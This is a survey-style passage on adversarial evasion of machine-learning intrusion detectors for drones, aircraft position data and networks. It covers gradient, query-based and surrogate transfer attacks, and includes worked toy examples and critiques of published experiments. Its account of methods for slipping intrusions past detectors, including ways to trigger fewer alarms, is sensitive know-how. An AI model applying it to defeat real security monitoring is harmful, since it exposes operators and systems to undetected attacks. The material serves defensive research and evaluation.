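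In a related problem with classifiers, Biggio and colleagues had found that gradient descent can move a sample into a region with no training data, where the score means little. They added a term that rewards the attack for staying near known benign samples, though this requires larger changes to the sample. The term would be useful to an attacker facing both a classifier and an anomaly detector.

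Attacks on decision trees can't follow a gradient, so they need a different kind of search. Each node of a tree compares one feature with a threshold, as *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains, and the path through the nodes ends at a leaf with a fixed output. If a tree raises an alarm when a residual exceeds 0.30, lowering the residual from 0.37 to 0.36 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, even though lowering it to 0.29 would stop the alarm.

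A white-box attacker can read that 0.30 from the model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, expressed the thresholds of whole forests as an optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve exactly, and found both random forests and boosted trees "extremely susceptible" to evasion. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search over combinations of leaves instead, which can be thousands of times faster. Because FGSM does not work on tree-based detectors, withstanding it is not evidence that they are robust to these attacks.

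### The test on Tello recordings

Richeson and colleagues applied FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack to drone intrusion detectors. Their data consisted of ten benign and ten malicious files from a Tello drone flying over a ten-foot-square pad, either undisturbed or under false data injection. They trained each detector on the 34 cyber features, on the 31 physical features, and on both sets fused. Each time, they first selected the most useful features.

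The four benchmark detectors, all trained on labelled attacks, were an SVM, a feedforward network, an LSTM and a Transformer, which weighs every time step in a sequence against the others. The fifth was the one-class detector that the researchers proposed as a defence. They call it an ensemble, but its parts run in series, with a Transformer autoencoder passing its output through a convolution layer to an LSTM.

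The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each detector's average fall in accuracy across the attacks on it, in percentage points.

| Features | Detector | Before evasion | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | SVM | 80.1 | 62.8 | 61.9 | not run | 17.8 |
| | Feedforward | 80.1 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 61.8 | 16.2 |
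| | LSTM | 95.7 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 21.0 |
| | Transformer | 96.5 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 22.6 |
| | Ensemble | 91.8 | 89.3 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 3.5 |
| Physical | SVM | 78.5 | 61.5 | 59.0 | not run | 18.3 |
| | Feedforward | 85.2 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 20.0 |
| | LSTM | 96.8 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 22.3 |
| | Transformer | 96.9 | 83.4 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| | Ensemble | 92.2 | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 3.6 |
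| Fused | SVM | 86.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | not run | 21.0 |
| | Feedforward | 91.4 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 19.7 |
| | LSTM | 98.4 | 86.0 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 18.8 |
| | Transformer | 98.9 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| | Ensemble | 94.5 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 2.8 |

The benchmark detectors lost about 20 points on average, while the ensemble lost about 3. Richeson and colleagues report ensemble losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.1 points for cyber, physical and fused features, which differ slightly from the averages of their plotted values. On fused features, the ensemble was less accurate than the Transformer before evasion but 14 points more accurate under BIM.

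Fusing the features raised every detector's accuracy, both before and during the attacks. The average drop in accuracy under attack shrank from about 21 to 19 points for the LSTM and Transformer, but grew from about 18 to 20 for the SVM and feedforward network.

On fused features, the LSTM and Transformer lost about ten points more under BIM than under FGSM, as expected for models whose gradients change as the input is perturbed. But the feedforward network on cyber features scored slightly higher under BIM. An iterated attack with the same budget should normally do at least as well as a single step, so BIM may have used too few steps or a poor step size. The paper doesn't report the number of steps or the step size.

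Accuracy also doesn't show how many intrusions got through. It can't fall by more than the share of test samples that were altered, so the largest drop in the table, 23.7 points, means that at least 23.7% of the test set was adversarial. The Transformer on fused features lost 22.6 points under BIM. Assuming its decisions on unaltered samples stayed the same, it went from right to wrong on 45% of the adversarial samples if they made up half the test set, or 90% if they made up a quarter, the share that Aboelmagd and colleagues describe for their later test.

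The budget is uncertain too. Richeson and colleagues chose an *ε* of 0.5 because it did significant damage "while remaining undetectable", but they report no check for detectability and do not say how they scaled the features. Aboelmagd and colleagues used the same budget on standardised recordings from the same testbed, which suggests that 0.5 means half a standard deviation per feature. With min-max scaling, it would be half of each feature's range, which would be a large change.

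### Whose gradients?

The equations Richeson and colleagues published do not describe a working evasion attack. Their FGSM formula uses a minus sign with the true label, which makes a sample easier to classify, although they write that the perturbation increases the loss. Their Carlini-Wagner formula minimises the distance from the original sample without requiring the detector's decision to change, so its solution is the original sample.

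The minus sign probably comes from earlier work on power grids. *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, by Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, used the same formula for customers who falsify their meter readings, and explained that subtracting the perturbation reduces the reported consumption. Takiddin and Ismail also co-wrote the drone study. Even for meter readings, though, subtracting the perturbation raises the reported consumption when the perturbation is negative.

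Since accuracy fell by 20 points, the code may well have used the correct sign. But the minus sign would also have lowered accuracy if the researchers perturbed benign samples, as their formulas state, and labelled the results malicious, because the perturbation would have made those samples look even more benign. The published description does not rule this out.

The SVM raises its own question. Richeson and colleagues left out the Carlini-Wagner attack because, they write, SVMs do not provide the necessary gradient information. Yet they report results for FGSM and BIM, which need gradients as well. An SVM does have a usable gradient. Its score is a weighted sum of kernel functions, which compare the input with stored training samples, and Biggio and colleagues give the derivative for several kernels, including the polynomial type that Richeson and colleagues chose:

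g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ · p(⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ

Here *xᵢ* are the stored samples, *yᵢ* their labels, *αᵢ* their learned weights, *p* the degree of the polynomial, and *b* and *c* constants. If Richeson and colleagues used this gradient, they could also have run the Carlini-Wagner attack. If they instead computed the perturbations on one of the neural networks and passed them to the SVM, the SVM results belong to the transfer setting.

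The same doubt applies to the ensemble, where it matters more. The FGSM and BIM formulas need a loss with a label. The four classifiers have one, but the ensemble has only its reconstruction error, and Richeson and colleagues do not explain how they attacked that. They could have backpropagated the error through the whole ensemble, because it is one differentiable chain. Aboelmagd and colleagues later called the evaluation white-box but did not specify which model supplied the gradients.

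If the adversarial samples came from one of the classifiers, the ensemble's 3-point loss is much weaker evidence of robustness. A perturbation computed to cross a classifier's boundary need not make a sample look like normal flight. It may well push the sample further from normal and raise the reconstruction error, so a one-class detector would catch it even without being robust to attacks computed against the detector itself. Running PGD against the ensemble's reconstruction error, from several random starts and on malicious samples that the ensemble had caught, would show whether it is robust to such attacks.

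## Black-box attacks that query the detector

An attacker without the detector's parameters cannot compute its gradient by backpropagation, but one who can submit inputs and read the detector's score can estimate the gradient from changes in that score. If the detector outputs only an alarm, the attacker can search for inputs at which the alarm stops. Both methods take many queries, which may be easy to make on a workbench but close to impossible against a drone in flight.

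### Estimating the gradient from scores

Zeroth-order optimisation minimises a function using only its values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used it to attack image classifiers. To find how the score *f* depends on feature *i*, the attacker submits the sample twice, once with that feature raised by a small amount *h* and once with it lowered by *h*:

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

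Here *eᵢ* is 1 for feature *i* and 0 for all others, so two queries give one component of the gradient.

The toy detector from the previous section has weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and it gives the malicious sample (1.0, −0.5, 0.6) a score of 1.4. With *h* = 0.1, six queries recover all three weights.

| Feature | Score when raised | Score when lowered | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.52 | 1.28 | 0.24 / 0.2 = 1.2 |
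| x₂ | 1.32 | 1.48 | −0.16 / 0.2 = −0.8 |
| x₃ | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5 |

The attacker can now take the same step as in the white-box case, 0.6 per feature, and a seventh query confirms that the detector raises no alarm.

The estimate is exact because this detector is linear. On a nonlinear model the error grows with *h*², so a small *h* is better, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues used 0.0001. If the detector rounded its score to two decimals, such a small change would not show, because both queries would return 1.40. The estimate need not be precise, though, since an attack like FGSM uses only the sign of each component.

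ZOO otherwise follows the Carlini-Wagner attack. The raw scores *Z* in that attack are internal to the network, so ZOO replaces them with the logarithms of the output probabilities *F*:

f(x′) = max( log F(malicious) − log F(benign), −κ )

Networks usually turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding raw scores. A detector that outputs its probabilities to enough decimal places therefore gives the attacker the same raw-score differences that the white-box attack uses.

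With 65 features, one gradient estimate takes 130 queries, and 100 steps take 13,000. A detector that takes ten time steps at once has 650 inputs, so the same attack needs 130,000 queries. These numbers are small compared with those for image attacks, where a single estimate for a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture takes 24,576 queries. ZOO avoids estimating the full gradient before every move by picking a feature at random, estimating its slope and changing it immediately. On 65 features, 13,000 queries would then allow 6,500 single-feature updates, or about 100 per feature.

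### Searching with alarms alone

Finite differences fail when the detector outputs only a label. All six queries in the table return "alarm", so every difference is zero. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) replaces the score with the distance the sample must move in a given direction before the decision changes. This distance usually varies continuously with the direction, and the attacker can measure it by binary search.

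Suppose the attacker has a recording of a benign sample, (1.0, 1.7, 0.6), which differs from the malicious one only in its second feature. The two samples are 2.2 apart, and the alarm stops once the second feature has moved 1.75 towards the benign value. A binary search with ten queries locates this point to within about 0.002, and six of those queries raise an alarm. The resulting sample evades the detector, but the change is nearly twice the smallest one possible, 0.92, so the rest of the attack searches for a direction that needs a smaller change.

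The boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, works by trial and error. It starts from a sample that the model already classifies as the attacker wants and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Each step combines a random sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original constant, with a small move towards it. If the result triggers an alarm, the attack discards it. The attack adjusts its sideways moves so that about half of them stay on the attacker's side of the boundary, and it shortens the moves towards the original as progress becomes harder.

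Each query returns only a yes or a no, and a rejected move brings the attack no closer to its goal. Brendel and colleagues counted about 1.2 million queries per image on a large photo classifier, while the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes through the same network. An attacker who accepts a small change rather than the smallest possible one can stop far earlier.

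Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the rejected moves too. Their attack also starts from a sample on the benign side, and each round begins with a binary search to bring it to the boundary. From there, the attack tries *B* random directions *u* at a small radius *r* and averages the answers:

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + r·u_b) · u_b

*φ* is +1 if the detector raises no alarm and −1 if it does, so *v* points roughly along the gradient, towards the benign side. The attack then takes a step along *v*, halving the step until the sample raises no alarm, and starts the next round. *B* begins at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so the first ten rounds use about 2,250 queries just to estimate *v*.

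The table gives median L2 distances from the original for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Of the image sets that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested, these are the closest in size to a drone detector's input.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |

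HopSkipJump's advantage is largest when the attacker can make only a few queries. All three attacks would probably need fewer queries against a detector with only 65 features. Aboelmagd and colleagues ran ZOO and the boundary attack on drone data under a fixed query limit, but they do not state the limit, so their study does not show how many queries an attack on a drone detector takes.

### Detectors made of decision trees

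Finite differences fail on decision trees for the same reason gradient attacks do, because the score changes only in steps and is flat between them. With the earlier threshold of 0.30 and a residual of 0.37, a small *h* gives two identical scores, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged. An *h* of 0.1 would cross the threshold, but the attacker does not know where the thresholds are, and a large *h* can cross several at once. Some neural networks present the same problem. Brendel and colleagues note that robust training can leave a plateau around each sample.

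Aboelmagd and colleagues attacked a random forest with five trees of depth two. Such a forest has at most 15 thresholds, so at least 50 of the 65 features have no effect on its score. The researchers report that ZOO nearly disabled this forest, but they do not give the step size *h*, and a small value would have made almost all of ZOO's gradient estimates zero.

Decision-based attacks avoid the problem because they start on the other side of the decision boundary and compare points that can be far apart. Cheng and colleagues found small evasive changes for boosted trees within 30,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested a random forest that first made each pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Against this model, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 with 3,000 queries, while the boundary attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

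These attacks can still get stuck on the jagged decision boundary of a tree ensemble. On a boosted-tree digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's changes were 8.4 times as large as the smallest that would fool the classifier (in the L-infinity norm), compared with 2.1 times for their own white-box method. A tree-based detector that withstands a query attack limited to changes of a given size may therefore still be easy to evade with changes of that size.

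### What an outsider could observe

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) identifies two obstacles to querying a network detector. The attacker must avoid triggering other defences and must also find out what the detector decided, since even unlimited queries are useless if the attacker cannot match each input to its output.

Drones make the second obstacle worse. The numerical score normally stays inside the detector's software, which rules out ZOO for an outsider. An observer on the ground might see the drone land or turn back after an alarm, but wind or a low battery can cause the same behaviour, and an operator may wait for several alarms before acting. At best, the observer gets one delayed and unreliable answer each time the drone reacts.

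The attacker also has to control the detector's inputs. A finite difference requires two inputs that differ in one feature and match in the other 64, but a flying drone's position, speed and battery level change between queries. Flight time is also limited. At two samples a second, the rate at which the Tello drone reported its physical state, 13,000 queries would take an hour and 48 minutes, about as long as 48 average flights in the UAV-SEAD dataset.

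Probing would set off alarms too. HopSkipJump gets the most information when its queries in random directions fall on both sides of the boundary, and each query on the malicious side raises an alarm. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on a photo classifier, it flagged 953 of HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries and 3,843 of the boundary attack's 4,555. A drone detector that checks two samples a second with a 1% false alarm rate would take about 350 flights of average length to produce 953 false alarms.

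An attacker can trigger fewer alarms by making more queries. In the toy example, moving from the benign sample towards the malicious one in steps of about 0.002 finds the boundary after about 210 queries and one alarm, compared with ten queries and six alarms for the binary search. This approach reduces alarms less in HopSkipJump, which uses most of its queries on random directions. Debenedetti and colleagues built a version that triggers fewer alarms, but it cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones.

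### Inferring the answer from side effects

In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) tried to attack a detector without using any of its output. Their target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset that contains simulated web, email, file-transfer and remote-login traffic but no drone traffic.

The attack first made random changes to captured traffic, typically a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation in size, and sent it back into the network while recording the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. One statistical method marked when these readings jumped, and another linked the jumps to four features: connection duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second. The attack then altered those features, with an *ε* of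 0.15 and 75 steps.

Recall fell from 97% to 44%, and accuracy from 99.25% to 48%. Ennaji and colleagues don't report an attack success rate, but if they used the same malicious samples before and after the attack, it hid between 55% and 58% of those the detector had originally caught. They don't report a query count either, and write only of "minimal interaction". Their lists of change points all end at 5,000, which suggests that the probing phase took 5,000 measurements. That is too many to call minimal, although the probes were meant to pass as normal traffic.

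The result is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. Precision also fell to 48%, and on a test set with equal classes these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 48%. The published procedure alters every sample, apparently including the benign ones. An operator would notice if a detector suddenly flagged about half of all normal traffic. The perturbation budget is also unclear, because one shift of 0.15 standard deviations is small, but 75 in the same direction add up to more than 11 standard deviations.

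Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack's stealth with an anomaly detector, which caught only 16% of the altered traffic. However, they had trained it on a mixture of benign and altered traffic, so it may have learned to treat both as normal. An outsider also may not have the access the attack needs. They might be able to measure response times and lost packets, but reading a detector's processor load and memory use generally requires access to the machine it runs on.

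### Owning the same drone

An attacker who has the device avoids most of these obstacles. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that decision-based attacks suit someone who physically holds a model locked by hardware protections, such as a phone's authentication system. A drone that an attacker has bought fits this description. If the manufacturer installs the same detector in every unit, and the buyer finds a way to feed it recorded data, the buyer can hold 64 features constant, record every alarm and repeat the process with no operator watching. At ten queries a second, 13,000 queries would take about 22 minutes.

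Aircraft of the same type may use different detectors. Both datasets in the study by Aboelmagd and colleagues come from one retail drone, the DJI Tello EDU, but the operator in their scenario trains a detector on its own flights. Another operator might run the detector at the ground station. In either case, a buyer's queries would reach a different detector from the operator's, so the attack would become a transfer attack. A buyer who can extract the detector's model doesn't need to query it.

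Aboelmagd and colleagues call query-based attacks the more realistic threat to deployed drones because the attacker needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the detector's parameters or architecture. In their tests, ZOO, a query-based attack, usually did more damage than the transfer attacks. Brendel and colleagues argue similarly about autonomous cars, since outsiders cannot observe their inner workings, and add that transfer attacks need information about the training data. Khanfor and colleagues also recommend testing drone detectors without assuming access to their internals.

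An attacker who cannot see inside a detector may not be able to see its outputs either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish a "no-box" setting, in which the attacker cannot query the target at all. This describes an outsider facing someone else's drone much better than the query setting does. Query attacks are realistic mainly when the attacker possesses the detector but cannot inspect its internals. Defenders can also use these attacks to test their own detectors, which they can query freely. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend the query attack HopSkipJump as a first test of any new defence because it works even where gradients are missing or misleading.

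## Transfer attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker who can neither inspect a drone's detector nor see its alarms can still build a similar detector, the surrogate, and craft perturbations that fool it. Perturbations that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task, which researchers call transferability. The attacker avoids the difficulty of querying a drone in flight, but cannot confirm in advance that a perturbation will work on the drone's detector.

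### Building the surrogate

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows which features the target uses, but not its training data, model type or parameters. The attacker collects data similar to the target's and trains a surrogate on them. For a drone, the data could be flight recordings from the same drone model or a public dataset such as the Tello recordings. The attacker labels the data using their knowledge of which flights were under attack. They then compute a perturbation on the surrogate with a white-box method such as FGSM or PGD, and add it to the malicious data that the target will receive.

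An attacker who can also query the target can label the surrogate's training data with the target's own decisions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that this improves the transfer rate because the surrogate learns the target's decision boundary, whereas transfer from a surrogate trained on independent labels depends partly on luck.

### The toy detector attacked through a surrogate

The toy detector scores the malicious sample (1.0, −0.5, 0.6) at 1.4. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has learned the weights 1.0, −0.2 and −0.4. The first weight is close to the target's, the second is too small in magnitude, and the third has the wrong sign. An FGSM step computed on the surrogate changes the target's score as follows.

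| Feature | Target weight | Surrogate weight | Step chosen on the surrogate | Change in the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.2 | 1.0 | −ε | −1.2ε |
| x₂ | −0.8 | −0.2 | +ε | −0.8ε |
| x₃ | 0.5 | −0.4 | +ε | +0.5ε |
| Total | | | | −1.5ε |

The white-box step lowered the score by 2.5*ε*, so evasion needed an *ε* above 0.56. The transferred step lowers it by only 1.5*ε*, so evasion needs an *ε* above 1.4 / 1.5 = 0.93. At *ε* = 0.6, where the white-box attack succeeded, the target still gives the transferred sample a score of 0.5 and raises the alarm.

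Underestimating the second feature's weight does not weaken the attack, because FGSM uses only the sign of each weight. The wrong sign on the third feature raises the score by 0.5*ε* instead of lowering it by 0.5*ε*, a difference of twice the feature's weight times *ε*. Leaving that feature alone would have lowered the score by 2.0*ε* in total and reduced the required budget to 0.70. An attacker who trains several surrogates can therefore do better by skipping features whose weights differ in sign between them.

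The surrogate also makes the attack look more successful than it is. With an intercept of −0.06, it scores the malicious sample at 0.8 and classifies it as benign once *ε* exceeds 0.5. A Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, would stop at the surrogate's boundary, where the target still scores the sample at 0.63. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to push the sample as far past the boundary as possible, which compensates for some of the disagreement between the two models.

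### Why perturbations carry over

Demontis and colleagues treat the target's loss near the sample as a straight line. Under an L2 budget of *ε*, a perturbation computed on the surrogate then raises the target's loss by

Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · R

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖₂ ‖∇ℓ‖₂)

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and ∇ℓ̂ the surrogate's. *R* is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 in a white-box attack, 0 if the gradients are at right angles, and negative if the perturbation makes the intrusion easier to detect. For the toy models *R* is 0.69, so an L2 attack needs a budget of 1.32 instead of 0.92.

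In the formula, the size of the target's gradient limits the damage from any surrogate, and the alignment *R* determines how much of that damage a particular surrogate achieves. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker retrained the model on another sample of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the perturbation may exploit a quirk of one training run.

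Even a poorly aligned surrogate can produce an effective attack when the detector has many features. The earlier example had 65 features with weights averaging 0.83, which we treat here as equal in size for simplicity. If the surrogate has the right sign on 52 of them, the 13 errors cancel 13 correct steps, leaving 60% of the white-box effect. A sample scoring 1.4 would then evade detection at an *ε* of about 0.043, compared with 0.026 for the white-box attack.

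Gradients align because models trained for the same task tend to rely on the same features. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in network traffic. They call a feature non-robust if a model depends on it heavily and a small change to it can reverse the decision. In one of their datasets, the total time between forward packets fell in a single narrow band for malicious traffic but varied widely for benign traffic. Moving a malicious sample just outside that band made it look benign.

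Attacks transferred better between models that shared more of these features. Overlap was measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set. With one network as the surrogate, the success rate was 35% against a model with an overlap of 0.42 and 92% against one with an overlap of 0.5. The comparison covers only five models, so such a steep rise probably has other causes too.

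Demontis and colleagues found that, within one type of model, simpler surrogates usually work better because their loss varies less. *NetGuise* (2026), a study of disguising traffic from censors' classifiers, got stronger and more stable transfer from the larger of two surrogates, while attacks built on the smaller one did poorly against Transformers. The two findings are compatible because the surrogates in *NetGuise* had different architectures.

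Papers also disagree about whether a surrogate should be hard to attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested one defended image classifier from each tenth of a robustness ranking and found no reliable link between robustness and quality as a surrogate. The correlations fell between −0.5 and 0.5, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

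### What breaks the transfer

Most transfer experiments train the surrogate and the target on the same dataset. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which studies attacks on images, points out that real attackers rarely have the target's training data, and that perturbations often overfit the surrogate's structure and random starting values. Attacks can be less effective even when the target has the same architecture as the surrogate. Those in *NetGuise* succeeded 89% to 94% of the time against the exact surrogate used to train them, but 5.8% to 14.4% less often against independently trained copies of the same design.

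Differences in scaling can weaken an attack without the attacker noticing. Suppose both models use height as a feature, but the attacker standardises it using calm indoor flights with a standard deviation of 2 metres, while the target's developers used flights with a standard deviation of 4 metres. A perturbation of 0.5 on the surrogate's scale is a change of 1 metre, which is only 0.25 on the target's scale, half the intended size.

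Flight conditions can reverse the effect as well as shrink it. A large tilt might indicate an attack indoors, where there is no wind, but be a normal response to wind outdoors. A surrogate trained indoors could then learn the wrong sign for that feature, as the toy surrogate did for its third feature.

Missing features matter less if the attacker has the important ones. When Zhang, Han and colleagues gave their attacker 20% of the target's features, success rates ranged from 47% to 78% across five detectors. With 40%, they ranged from 57% to almost 100%. A surrogate trained on 1% of the target's training data achieved a success rate of at least 90%. However, it used the same model type as the target, and its random sample came from the same network under the same conditions. A drone attacker may therefore be hindered less by having few recordings than by having recordings of flights unlike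 the target's.

### Evidence from aircraft-position data

Apart from the tests by Aboelmagd and colleagues on Tello recordings, the closest evidence comes from crewed aviation. Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude, speed and heading over ADS-B, a system without encryption or authentication. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* (2024), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained four anomaly detectors on 50 recorded flights. They tested the detectors on 40 other flights, into which they inserted simulated anomalies such as a slow drift in altitude.

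Two of the detectors, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), predict the next readings and measure the error. The other two, an encoder-decoder and a variational autoencoder, reconstruct their input, as the drone autoencoders do. The researchers computed perturbations on the LSTM with an *ε* of 0.07 and applied them to the other three detectors. They used FGSM, BIM and their own attack, TNAI-FGSM, which averages the gradient over neighbouring time steps and accumulates it from one iteration to the next. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percent.

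| Attack computed on the LSTM | GRU | Encoder-decoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.63 | 17.41 | 14.24 |
| BIM | 23.54 | 21.74 | 17.48 |
| TNAI-FGSM | 36.87 | 35.38 | 28.53 |

The GRU, the model most similar to the LSTM, lost the most accuracy under every attack, and the variational autoencoder lost the least. The attacks were also somewhat weaker when transferred. BIM computed directly on the GRU had cut its accuracy by about 33 points, from 90% to 57%, at a smaller *ε* of 0.05.

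These losses probably come from false alarms rather than missed intrusions. Luo and colleagues reported only accuracy for the transfer test, but for the direct attacks they reported errors on normal and anomalous data separately. TNAI-FGSM made all the data look more abnormal, raising the variational autoencoder's false alarm rate from 5% to 91% and lowering the share of anomalies it missed from 8% to 2%. The transfer test used the same attacks, which had also produced false alarms and fewer misses when applied directly to the LSTM.

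The result matters for drones because a flood of false alarms could lead an operator to ignore the detector, but it is weak evidence that a disguised intrusion would transfer. A sample can look abnormal in many ways, most of which different detectors will flag, whereas a disguised intrusion has to fall within what the unseen detector classifies as normal.

### One neural surrogate against fifteen network detectors

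Alatawi ran the broadest of these tests, on records of ordinary office and internet-of-things traffic containing twenty kinds of attack. The surrogate was a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Alatawi perturbed malicious records with eight attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary), JSMA (which alters the few most influential features), two versions of Carlini-Wagner, ZOO and HopSkipJump. The last two are query attacks, but Alatawi used them to query only the surrogate.

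The fifteen detectors include the surrogate. For each one, Alatawi reports the detection rate on ordinary attacks and on the mixture of ordinary and adversarial attacks. The success rates below are calculated from these two rates using the mixing formula given earlier, and the false alarm rates are calculated from the balanced accuracies. Rounding could put both derived columns off by a point or two.

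| Detector | Detection rate before attack | False alarm rate before attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 6% | 25% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 91% | 1% | 32% |
| Linear model, stochastic gradient descent | 82% | 16% | 37% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 94% | 2% | 44% |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 93% | 7% | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 16% | 45% |
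| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 1% | 52% |
| Naive Bayes | 54% | 14% | 59% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 97% | 1% | 63% |
| Single decision tree | 97% | 1% | 63% |
| Extra trees | 97% | 1% | 65% |
| Random forest | 97% | 1% | 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 5% | 72% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 97% | 65% | 80% |
| The surrogate network | 92% | 2% | 82% |

The attacks succeeded 82% of the time on the surrogate and 54% on average on the other fourteen detectors. Model family explains little of the variation. The multilayer perceptron, the model most closely related to the surrogate, resisted the attacks better than every tree model except LightGBM, and attack success on the boosted-tree models ranged from 25% to 63%. LightGBM's lead comes partly from its lower alarm threshold, since it also flagged about 6% of benign traffic. The perceptron's result is more impressive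 because it raised few false alarms.

A small fall in detection rate can be misleading. The rate for linear discriminant analysis fell by only seven percentage points, one of the smallest falls in the study, but the model had already missed 57% of ordinary attacks.

PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. HopSkipJump averaged 53% and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner 47%, while JSMA and the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner did worst. This mostly fits the toy example, in which attacks that stop at the surrogate's boundary transfer badly, but DeepFool is an exception because it transferred well even though it also looks for a small change. Alatawi ran all eight attacks with a common configuration but doesn't report the perturbation budgets, so some of the differences may come from larger changes to the data. The attacks altered feature values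 directly, and Alatawi does not claim that real packets could carry the same changes.

### Reaching detectors made of trees

Results for tree models differ widely between studies. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found decision trees much more vulnerable than neural networks to attacks computed on other kinds of model. By contrast, Zhang, Han and colleagues found that attacks computed on a neural network fooled other neural networks about half the time, but fooled XGBoost, a tree model, only 0.64% of the time on one dataset and 3.40% on another.

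The attack by Zhang, Han and colleagues stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, so its samples lie barely past the surrogate's boundary. A minimal change computed on a smooth network may not cross any of a tree's thresholds, which may partly explain why samples that fool the surrogate can fail against a tree-based detector.

To address this, they combined neural and tree models in the surrogate and gave more weight to the models that were hardest to fool. Because the combination has no usable gradient, they estimated one by querying their own surrogate in random directions. This raised success to between 35% and 100%, depending on the target. Restricting the changes to the non-robust features added about 30% on average with a combined surrogate.

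The mixed surrogate also worked on KitNET, a network detector made of autoencoders. On packet data, the mixed attack evaded KitNET 70% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a Carlini-Wagner attack computed on a neural surrogate. The low rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack supports the earlier suspicion about the drone ensemble of Richeson and colleagues, that a one-class detector can look almost immune to perturbations computed on a classifier. The mixed attack's success shows that a transfer attacker can get past such a detector without its gradients.

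In a laboratory network of twelve computers, Zhang, Han and colleagues limited the attacker to 10% of the data and half of the features. The detection rate fell from 92% to 12% for botnet traffic and from 98% to 16% for flooding attacks.

Attacks built on a plain neural surrogate can also fool tree-based detectors if the perturbation budget is large. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues attacked detectors for electric-vehicle charging stations. The detectors read six features, such as energy used, cost and session length. The test is gray-box because the attacker has the training data but not the model. The table gives detection rates at an *ε* of 0.31. MI-FGSM is an iterated FGSM that accumulates gradients, and DIM randomly transforms the input at each step.

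| Detector | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 87.7% |
| LightGBM | 89.2% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 85.9% |
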